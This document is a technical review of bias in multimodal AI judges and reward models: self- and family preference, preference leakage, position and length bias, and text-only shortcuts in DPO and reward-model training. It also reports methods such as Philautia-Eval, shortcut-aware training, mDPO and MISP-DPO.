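A judge may also favour an answer because of which model wrote it or where it appears in the prompt. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own text, and family preference is its tendency to overrate text from related models. Both can affect preference training when the same model family writes and judges the answers.

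### Favouritism or better answers

A language model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. It still assigns that text high probability when judging it, and earlier research found that text-only judges overrate such text. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, expected multimodal judges to share this bias. A judge may also overrate text from related models, though less strongly, because models with a common base model or training data find similar text probable. Misread images may be another cause. A model that mistakes a bow for a blowgun when writing a caption will probably make the same mistake when judging it, so the wrong caption will seem accurate.

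Counting how often a judge picks its own answers over another model's can't separate bias from quality, because a good model should often win. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-only judges, models the chance that a judge picks its own answer as $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the true difference in quality and $b$ is the judge's bias. A win rate of 60% is equally consistent with an unbiased judge whose answers are better ($\delta = 0.4$, $b = 0$) and a biased judge whose answers are only as good as the other model's ($\delta = 0$, $b = 0.4$).

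One measure of self-preference is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from the pooled verdict of three other strong models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0%. The pooled verdict put it at 54.5%, higher than Qwen's own figure, so the gap between Qwen's and Llama's judgments is not good evidence that Qwen favoured itself. Nor does the result prove that Qwen underrated itself, because the pooled verdict matched human choices on 74 of 100 test items.

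### How Philautia-Eval works

Koyama and colleagues' method, Philautia-Eval, compares each judge's scores with those of the other judges. Twelve multimodal models each wrote one-sentence captions for the same 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions as references and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

Averaging over the images gives a matrix $\Phi$, in which $\Phi_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s average score for captions by model $i$. The researchers standardised it twice:

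$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\mathrm{std}_i(\Phi_{ij})}, \qquad \tilde\Phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\mathrm{std}_j(z_{ij})}.$$

The first step removes differences in strictness between judges, column by column. These differences were large, with DeepSeek-VL2 giving an average score of 0.819 and Molmo 0.490. The second step removes differences in quality between caption writers, row by row, as far as the judges agree on them. A model's philautia score is the entry where it judges its own captions, $\tilde\Phi_{ii}$.

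An invented example with three models shows the effect. Each cell gives the raw score out of 100, followed by the values after the first and second steps.

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 70 → 0.71 → −1.41 | 60 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
| Model B | 80 → 0.00 → −0.71 | 70 → 0.71 → 1.41 | 50 → 0.00 → −0.71 |
| Model C | 70 → −1.22 → 0.71 | 40 → −1.41 → −1.41 | 40 → −1.22 → 0.71 |

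A's captions are probably the best, because C, a much stricter judge, ranks them first. So although A gives its own captions the highest raw score in the table, this doesn't establish that it favours itself. Only B rates B's captions level with A's, and B has the highest philautia score, 1.41.

The example also shows that a judge can get a high philautia score without favouring itself. A and C rank the captions identically, yet each scores 0.71. B's favouritism towards itself lowers the standardised scores it gives A and C, so the scores they give themselves look generous by comparison. The effect is smaller with twelve judges, but if eleven agreed perfectly and the twelfth marked down every model but itself, each of the eleven would still score 0.30.

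### What the twelve judges did

All twelve philautia scores were positive, both with and without reference captions. The table gives six of them.

| Judge | With reference captions | Without reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

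The high scores are good evidence of self-preference. No entry in a standardised row of twelve can exceed 3.32, so InternVL's rating of its own captions was almost as far above the other judges' ratings as the method allows. The lowest scores are also positive, but this is weaker evidence because one biased judge can easily push the other judges' scores above zero.

Philautia scores are relative, so they do not measure how many points a judge adds to its own work. Each score is divided by the spread of its row, so a small bonus becomes a large score when the other judges agree closely, much as GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. A single outlier widens the spread and shrinks the score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions exceptionally low, at −3.25, and removing LLaVA-1.5 raised Qwen's score with references from 0.49 to 0.934. The scores also depend on what the judge receives alongside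 the caption, as Molmo's fall from 2.62 to 0.86 shows.

In one possible case of self-preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. Most judges scored this caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it full marks (1.000), although its scores as a judge averaged 0.761. Gemini may have favored its own wording, or it may have mistaken the wood for beehives both times. The distinction matters little when training a policy on these scores, because the judge rewards a hallucination either way.

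Koyama and colleagues tested only captioning and note that their results may not apply to tasks such as visual question answering. Lee and colleagues found signs of self-preference in newer multimodal judges on a wider range of tasks. However, they compared the average scores that judges gave to answers from three models, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the quality of the answers.

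### Preference for related models

Four of the 12 models in Philautia-Eval use a Qwen language model as their base: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four models. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30), which inherited parts of its training pipeline.

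A common origin does not explain all of the judges' preferences. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although different companies built them. Nobody outside those companies can check whether their training data overlapped. InternVL2.5 favoured LLaVA-1.5 but marked down LLaVA-OneVision.

Text-only research also finds that the bias varies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measured how much more each judge favoured a related model than human annotators did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. By this measure, most pairs of judge and related model showed a bias towards the related model. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that only eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, while nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

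Researchers compared answers that two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured a model's bias as the rate at which it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against 42.2%. These results depend on the benchmark judges' scores, so if those judges overrated Claude's answers, Claude's bias against its own answers would look larger than it was. Developers would still need to measure the judge they plan to use rather than assume that it favours itself.

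### When the judge and the answers come from one family

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use "preference leakage" for the inflated score that a judge gives a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. All of the experiments in their paper, *Preference Leakage*, used text.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against one another. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, the leakage score for two teachers is

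$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_{ij}}{\bar W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_{ji}}{\bar W_{ji}}\right], \qquad \bar W_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}.$$

If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%. Because both teachers judge the same students, a better student does not by itself raise the score.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% over two benchmarks. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage was not universal. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the team also varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data:

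| Relation of the judge to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Those students imitated their teachers' answers directly. A teacher has less influence in preference training, because it only chooses between answers. When the researchers used DPO on pairs labelled by each teacher, the leakage score was 5.2%. The labels therefore seem to have passed on some of the judge's preferences, though the effect was only 2.7% on one of the two benchmarks.

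Style and format appear to account for much of the judges' preference for their own students' answers. The judges could not reliably recognise these answers, but a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Having another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting instead cut it to 9.8%. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting two models' answers in one common style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

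A multimodal preference dataset could pass on family preference in the same way. If its answers come from several models and the judge has a bias of $b = 0.4$ towards a related one, that model's answer wins about 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. DPO or a reward model can then learn to use that model's style as a shortcut for predicting which answer is preferred. If the judge and the related model also make the same visual error, the labels may reward that error. Evaluating the trained policy with the same judge would then make these faults look like improvements. This is an inference from two lines of research, since Koyama and colleagues did not train a policy on their judges' scores and the leakage experiments did not use images.

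In reinforcement learning with GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the policy, so any bonus the judge gives equally to all of them cancels out. A judge related to the policy can still bias training if it makes the same visual mistakes or favors the answers most typical of their shared style. Alibaba used a related judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, when training Qwen3-VL, but that judge compared responses with a reference, which leaves less room for its own preferences.

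### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it tends to choose the answer in a particular place, such as the first. *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2024 benchmark paper, reported this bias in two early multimodal models, LLaVA and CogVLM. Newer models still show it when they compare images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of generated images from HPDv3, a dataset of human preferences, before and after swapping the images. The last column adds a rubric, a written list of criteria, along with examples of human preferences. All figures are percentages of agreement with people.

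| Judge | Original order | Swapped order | Swapped order with rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 | 49.9 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7 | 56.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 61.5 | 86.3 |

Gaps this large imply that the original order usually puts the preferred image on the same side. Otherwise, a judge's bias would raise its accuracy on some pairs and lower it on others in both orders. If the preferred image was always on that side in the original order, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that side about 65% of the time across both orders, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. A rubric that the judge wrote without human examples helped little, reducing GPT-5's gap from 32.6 to 28.2 points.

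The same Gemini model appears to have much less position bias on text. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), its choices departed from an even split by only 3.8 percentage points, and the range across 21 text judges was 0.2 to 19.2 points. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as medium, but a good result on text does not guarantee one on images. The favoured position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), another text-only study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on summaries, of which 794 consistently favoured the second position and one the first.

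For video, *AesRM* (2026) reports that swapping the order reversed the preferences of UniRM, a general-purpose reward model, in 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.4% on another. If a pipeline always lists one model's answers first instead of randomizing the order, position bias becomes a preference for or against that model.

### MJ1's consistency reward

Developers can also train a judge to ignore position. Kumar and colleagues trained their judge, MJ1, using GRPO and a reward with three parts: up to 0.2 for the required format, 1 for the correct choice, and 1 for consistency. Before they introduced this reward, the model chose answer A about twice as often as answer B, although the correct labels were balanced.

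To check consistency, the training program swaps the two answers and the references to them in the judge's notes. It then deletes the judge's evaluation and scores and has the judge write them again. The judge earns the consistency reward only if it prefers the same answer after the swap. Each group contains 32 original verdicts and their 32 swapped continuations.

This largely removed the preference for answer A. MJ1 reached 77.0% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, though that result reflects the whole training recipe. The check can miss some position bias because the model does not rewrite its earlier observations after the swap. If position influenced those observations, the error moves with the answer and the judge still earns the reward. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge could be consistent without using the image. For instance, a judge that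 always picks the longer answer would pass every swap.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied answer order, length, format and the model named as the source during training so that their judge would not rely on these cues. On a human-labelled text benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, up from 69.6% before training. Without the training stage aimed at these biases, agreement was still 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training.

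### Length bias in accurate judges

Swapping the positions of answers doesn't correct judges' bias toward longer ones, which overlaps with the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues measured. Lee and colleagues asked five multimodal judges to choose between an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning, and found that added words swayed the judges more than a change of order did.

An accurate judge can still be biased. *Judging the Judges* (2025) tested vision-language judges on questions about charts and found that LLaVA-Critic-7B was the most accurate but also had the strongest length bias. A developer who chose a judge by accuracy alone would have picked the one most likely to train a policy to write longer answers.

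## Text-only shortcuts in reward models and direct preference training

A judge's bias toward length or a familiar style harms training only if the model being trained can learn it from the labels. Regardless of the judge, the way developers produce the rejected answers can also leave traces in the text that the model can learn. Li, Wen and colleagues measured the effect of such traces by training reward models with and without the images.

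### Reward models that barely need the image

The team used the three datasets described earlier: VLFeedback (rated by GPT-4V), POVID (planted errors) and RLHF-V (human corrections). They split each dataset into training and test sets that shared no images. They trained one reward model per dataset, each starting from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They tested every reward model on all three test sets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher.

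| Training data | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID got every POVID test pair right but did no better than chance on RLHF-V.

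The amount of training data does not explain the differences. With only 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 training instructions, the model still averaged 78.8% on the other datasets, against 79.3% with all of them. (Each VLFeedback instruction comes with four answers and so up to six pairs, which means that even the reduced set may have held more pairs than RLHF-V's 5,265.)

Next, the researchers removed the images from training, from testing or from both. These are the results on each model's own dataset:

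| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone is nearly enough to predict the labels. This is harmful only if the standard models, which were trained with images, ignored them. The last row is evidence that they mostly did, since they lost only 2.8 points when tested without images.

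Predicting a label from text alone is sometimes legitimate. An answer that contradicts itself is bad whatever the photograph shows, and *BaseReward*, a 2025 study of how to build multimodal reward models, found that text-only preference data helped them. A cue is a shortcut when it stops working on other datasets. The text-only models did poorly on the other two datasets, and this matters more than the 1.2 points.

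### How POVID's planted errors reveal the label

Li, Wen and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4V planted errors in POVID's rejected answers, it often added descriptive details that the question had not asked for. If the question is how many bicycles there are, the preferred answer might be "There are two bicycles" and the rejected one "There are three bicycles, next to a parked scooter." A reward model can learn to penalize the unrequested detail without counting the bicycles. The team illustrated the problem, but did not measure its extent, with a single constructed example. After they slightly reworded both answers, neither the standard model nor the text-only model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

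Answer length may also help explain why POVID transfers so badly. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore be right on up to 68.5% of POVID's pairs but on at most 32.2% of RLHF-V's. Length is only a small part of the explanation, though. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers removed test pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as the rejected one.

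### Shortcut-failure degradation

To find out how much a standard reward model depends on text when it meets new data, Li, Wen and colleagues used the text-only model as a detector. Let $M$ be the standard model and $M_t$ a text-only model with the same starting weights and the same training pairs. The text-only model divides a test set from another dataset into pairs it gets right and pairs it gets wrong. Shortcut-failure degradation (SFD) is the difference in the standard model's accuracy between the two groups:

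$$\mathrm{SFD} = \mathrm{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ right}) - \mathrm{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ wrong}).$$

In a hypothetical test set of 400 pairs, the text-only model gets 240 right. If the standard model gets 200 of those 240 right (83.3%) but only 70 of the other 160 (43.8%), its SFD is the difference, 39.6 points. The measured SFDs ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data, with a mean of 39.5.

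The pairs on which the text-only model fails may simply be harder. Blurry photographs, near-identical answers and wrong labels would make both models fail more often and produce a gap without any shortcut. Li, Wen and colleagues reply that SFD isolates dependence on text from other weaknesses. They compare the failed pairs to the "worst group" in research on robustness, the group of examples where a correlation from training does not hold, such as cows photographed away from grass. Their reply explains how they interpret the gap, but it doesn't test whether harder pairs produce it, and they did not measure difficulty separately.

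Their results give some evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Difficulty alone should not push accuracy below 50%, the level expected from guessing. The POVID model scored 47.8% on RLHF-V overall, and its accuracy must have been lower still on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, because SFD was at least 14.2 points in every combination. If the text-only model was right on half of the pairs, the POVID model scored at most 40.7% on the other half. A model that does worse than guessing is probably following a misleading cue, although wrong labels could have the same effect.

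A proper control would split the test set with a second standard reward model, trained with images but from a different random start. If that produced an equally large gap, shared difficulty would be the better explanation. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* suggests another approach, a statistical model that divides a question's difficulty into image-only, text-only and cross-modal parts, though it does this for benchmark questions and not for preference pairs.

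Processing images in more detail and using larger models did not remove the problem. Cutting each image into up to 12 pieces instead of six hardly reduced SFD. Models trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V at all three sizes tested, from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

### Shortcut-aware training

If the text-only model's failures mark the pairs that need the image, a developer can give those pairs more weight in training. Li, Wen and colleagues train the two models side by side. For each pair $i$, let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the standard model's Bradley-Terry loss and $\mathcal{L}_{t,i}$ the text-only model's. The pair's weight, which they call the shortcut-failure coefficient, and the new loss are

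$$w_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{t,i}}{\mathcal{L}_i + \mathcal{L}_{t,i}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sa}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i\big].$$

The algorithm treats $w_i$ as a constant when it computes gradients, because training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking the weights. After training, the developer discards the text-only model, so the finished reward model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

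For example, if the text-only model scores the preferred answer one point below the other answer and the standard model scores it one point above, their losses are 1.31 and 0.31, and the weight is 0.81. If the text-only model scores the preferred answer two points above the other and the standard model scores the two answers equally, the losses are 0.13 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.15. The weight is 0.50 when both models have the same loss.

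The researchers also give an idealised account of the weight. If the image removes a share $\rho$ of the uncertainty about the label that remains once the text is known, the weight for well-trained models is about $1/(2-\rho)$. It ranges from 0.5, where the image adds nothing, to 1, where the image settles the label, so the correction is mild, at most a factor of two.

The correction nevertheless raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy on the datasets the models were trained on fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, as expected if the models relied less on cues that work only on those datasets. SFD fell in all six combinations, which is the best indirect evidence that it measures something besides difficulty. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the weights also favour training pairs that are hard to judge from text for any reason. The gains were smaller for smaller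 models, at 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion.

The team then checked whether the reward models could pick good answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, each reward model chose one, and GPT-4o graded the choice. The table shows results for two of the three benchmarks. Without a reward model, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet and 73.3 on LLaVA-Bench.

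| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet, standard | MM-Vet, shortcut-aware | LLaVA-Bench, standard | LLaVA-Bench, shortcut-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 50.2 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 47.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 44.5 | 73.1 | 79.6 |

In three cases, the answer that a standard reward model ranked highest out of 64 was worse than an unselected answer. The shortcut-aware version did better every time. Some of these differences may reflect GPT-4o's own strong informativeness bias.

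In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also used the two VLFeedback reward models for reinforcement learning on about 80,000 samples. The policy's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 73.3 to 76.3 with the standard model and to 77.8 with the shortcut-aware one. Its MM-Vet score barely changed, ending at 43.5 and 44.1 respectively.

In the same version, the standard POVID model scored 74.5% on VL-RewardBench, well above GPT-4o's 65.8% and the standard VLFeedback model's 54.2%. Yet the VLFeedback model selected better answers on all three benchmarks. A developer choosing by VL-RewardBench score would have picked the POVID model, which had learned to spot planted errors. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise found that reward models with higher accuracy on preference benchmarks do not necessarily select better outputs from a policy, and it names length bias among the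 shortcuts that benchmark scores can hide.

### DPO without the images

With DPO, the policy learns shortcuts directly from the preference pairs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues raised this problem in June 2024 with the experiment mentioned earlier. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, an early release of the GPT-4V-labelled VLFeedback data. They then repeated the training with every image deleted. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers for quality and hallucination, the policy trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The researchers called this unconditional preference, meaning that the policy learns which answers to prefer regardless of the image.

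The experiment is suggestive, but ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6, which left little gain to lose when the images were deleted. The result could mean that the policy ignored the images in training, or that it learned little at all. The result for a second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is more concerning. After ordinary DPO with images, it hallucinated in 65% of its answers, up from 57%.

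### Why the loss can fall without the image

The DPO loss itself does not require the policy to use the image. Write $m$ for the image and $q$ for the question, and divide the policy's implicit reward into a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends on the image as well:

$$s_\theta(m,q,y) = u(q,y) + v(m,q,y).$$

If $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are the preferred answer's leads over the rejected answer in each part, the loss on one pair is

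$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta u + \Delta v).$$

The loss depends only on the sum $\Delta u + \Delta v$. Before training, both leads are zero and the loss is 0.693. If the policy learns a text cue that raises $\Delta u$ to 3, the loss drops to 0.049 even though $\Delta v$ is still zero.

The text cue also reduces how much the policy learns from the image. The gradient with respect to $\Delta v$ has size $\sigma(-\Delta u - \Delta v)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.047 when $\Delta u$ reaches 3 and $\Delta v$ is still 0. Whichever part the policy learns first removes most of the gradient for the other, and wording is usually easier to learn than the contents of a photograph.

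This works only if the text cue is right for most pairs. Suppose the data also included a photograph of three bicycles with the same two answers and the opposite label. The text part would then help on one pair exactly as much as it hurt on the other, and the best total loss without the image would be

$$\min_{\Delta u}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta u) - \log\sigma(-\Delta u)\big] = 2\log 2,$$

the same as before training. Only $\Delta v$ could lower it. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain such mirrored pairs, because the answers are written for one image and appear with no other.

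An unconditional preference doesn't make a policy blind. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, and the reference model already used the image to some extent. From the definition of the implicit reward,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\; e^{(\Delta u + \Delta v)/\beta}.$$

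Suppose the reference model reads the photograph correctly and makes "two bicycles" four times as probable as the detailed answer with three. Training on a biased judge's labels then gives the detailed answer a lead of 0.2 in the text part of the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Wang, Zhou and colleagues used, this lead multiplies the detailed answer's relative probability by 7.4, making it 1.8 times as probable as the correct answer. The policy still uses the photograph, but a general preference for detail now outweighs the photograph's effect.

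*PEA-DPO* (2026) distinguishes two failures, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. A policy is insensitive *across* images if replacing the right image with a wrong one has little effect on which answer it favours ($\Delta v$ near zero). It is insensitive *within* an image if it can't reliably produce the right answer even with the right image.

### mDPO's image and anchor terms

Wang, Zhou and colleagues responded with mDPO, which adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first compares two images for the same answer. With $m_w$ as the original image and $m_l$ as a degraded one, it is

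$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(m_w,q,y_w) - s_\theta(m_l,q,y_w)\big).$$

The question and answer are identical on both sides, so the text part $u(q,y_w)$ cancels. This loss term stays at 0.693 until the answer's implicit reward depends on the image. The image $m_l$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original, which worked best among the methods tested.

The other addition addresses a side effect of DPO. Ordinary DPO depends only on the gap between two answers, and the gap can widen while both become less probable. An implicit reward of −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one gives a comfortable lead of 3, although the preferred answer is now less likely than before training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues saw this happen often, so they added an anchor:

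$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(m_w,q,y_w) - \delta\big).$$

With mDPO's default of $\delta = 0$, the anchor term is 1.31 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is −1 and 0.31 when it is +1. The term therefore pushes the policy to make the preferred answer more probable in absolute terms. The full mDPO loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms.

When trained on the same 10,000 pairs, Bunny scored 2.96 on MMHalBench with mDPO and 2.28 with DPO, and its hallucination rate was 42% with mDPO and 56% with DPO. Human evaluators judged mDPO's answers as good as or better than DPO's in 89% of cases. Part of the improvement may come from describing less of the image. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, mDPO's descriptions covered 67.4% of the objects in the image, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

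The image term could replace a text shortcut with a visual one, because a policy can satisfy it by recognising that an image is a crop, without checking the answer against what the image shows.

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) also raises a mathematical objection. Ordinary DPO can leave out the part of the reward that depends only on the input, because it cancels when both answers share an input. In the image term the two inputs differ, so the omitted parts don't cancel, and the remainder shifts the target by an unknown amount for every training example. Some later methods add a mirrored comparison, in which the second image has its own correct answer, and that answer should fit the second image better than the first. Recognising the altered image then no longer helps, because each image is preferred in one comparison and rejected in the other.

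### Several rejected images

A single rejected image can also teach too narrow a lesson. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a picture of a green apple as the rejected image. The policy may learn to avoid green and nothing about the wrong fruit or the wrong setting. Their method, MISP-DPO, compares the right image $m_w$ with several wrong ones at once, using the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

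$$p(m_w \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{s_\theta(m_w,q,y_w)}}{e^{s_\theta(m_w,q,y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_\theta(m_i,q,y_w)}}.$$

With one rejected image ($N=1$), this is the same as the mDPO image term. The model is less likely to rule out every rejected image using a single cue, such as colour, when there are more of them.

The rejected images come from COCO, a large public collection of photographs. CLIP, an existing model, turns images and text into comparable vectors, and a small network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the difference between the right image and each candidate into separate features. The selection favours candidates that differ strongly from the right image, that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and that differ from one another. Three rejected images worked best, and using five worsened the results on one benchmark.

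Li, Wang and colleagues trained three models on RLHF-V and averaged the improvement over the untrained model across five benchmarks:

| Model | DPO | mDPO | MISP-DPO, random images | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +21.1% | +0.2% | +22.2% | +30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +3.9% | −1.2% | −0.4% | +5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +13.1% | +10.5% | +8.6% | +19.9% |

mDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all three models, the reverse of the original finding. The set-up may partly explain this. The team ran mDPO with $\beta = 0.1$, as in the original paper, but ran their own method with 0.5 and found that it did worse at 0.1. They also describe mDPO's rejected image as made by a diffusion process, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues had settled on cropping. The training data differed as well. Still, mDPO's advantage didn't carry over to the new models and data without retuning.

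Adding random images did worse than ordinary DPO on both Qwen models, so any benefit depends on which images the developer picks. The benefit was also modest on the strongest of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 11.46% whether it was trained with DPO or MISP-DPO.

### When the text and the image disagree

A more direct way to see what a policy relies on is to give it text and an image that support different answers. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, did this with written passages. One passage arrived as text and another as a picture of text, and the two supported different wrong answers to a question that the model could answer correctly from memory. If $I$ and $T$ are the rates at which the model consistently gave the image's answer and the text's answer, the image-over-text gap is

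$$G = \frac{I - T}{I + T} \times 100.$$

Before extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever source came last. The researchers then trained it with DPO on pairs in which the true answer was preferred and the answer in a misleading image was rejected. The shares in the table are derived from $G$ and exclude cases where the model followed neither source consistently.

| Order of the sources | $G$ before DPO | $G$ after DPO | Share following the image, before | Share following the image, after |
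|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 68.47 | 65.57 | 84% | 83% |
| Image, then text | −68.89 | −88.08 | 16% | 6% |

DPO barely reduced the model's reliance on misleading images when the image came last. When the text came last, the model relied even more on the text, which was just as wrong. The image supported the rejected answer in every training pair, which may explain these results. The policy could fit all the labels by rejecting whatever the image supported, without learning to tell which source was reliable.

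Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers instead of comparing two, did somewhat better. It narrowed the gap from 73.82 to 52.04 when the image came last and from −68.97 to −67.07 when the text came last. But it used different training data, which included images paired with descriptions that did not match them, so the comparison doesn't establish that DPO is the worse method. The experiment also used pictures of text, so it is weak evidence about photographs. Still, it shows that training on a preference dataset about images can make a policy rely more on text.

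### Shortcuts from labels and shortcuts from construction

The three datasets that Li, Wen and colleagues studied do not support blaming AI judges for all of this.

| Dataset | What decided the label | How the two answers differ | Text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V's ratings | Usually written by different models | 85.4% |
| POVID | The original answer always wins | GPT-4V inserted errors into one | 99.5% |
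| RLHF-V | The corrected answer always wins | A person corrected parts of one | 85.5% |

Only VLFeedback used an AI judge to choose the winners. The strongest shortcut is in POVID, where no judge compared the answers and the labels are mostly correct. It arises because one answer was rewritten and the other was not. Similar risks arise in datasets whose rejected answers come from giving a model corrupted images or misleading prompts, a practice that *DA-DPO* (2026) describes. Human involvement does not prevent these shortcuts either, since RLHF-V involved humans and its text-only accuracy is almost identical to VLFeedback's.

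VLFeedback's shortcut could have either origin. GPT-4V may have preferred fuller answers just for being fuller, which would be a fault in the labels. But the answers came from 12 models of very different quality, and even a perfect judge would have preferred the stronger models' answers most of the time. The style of those models would then predict the winner without any judge bias. Text-only accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but having people relabel the same pairs could, because a cue that predicts GPT-4V's choices but not the human choices must come from the judge.

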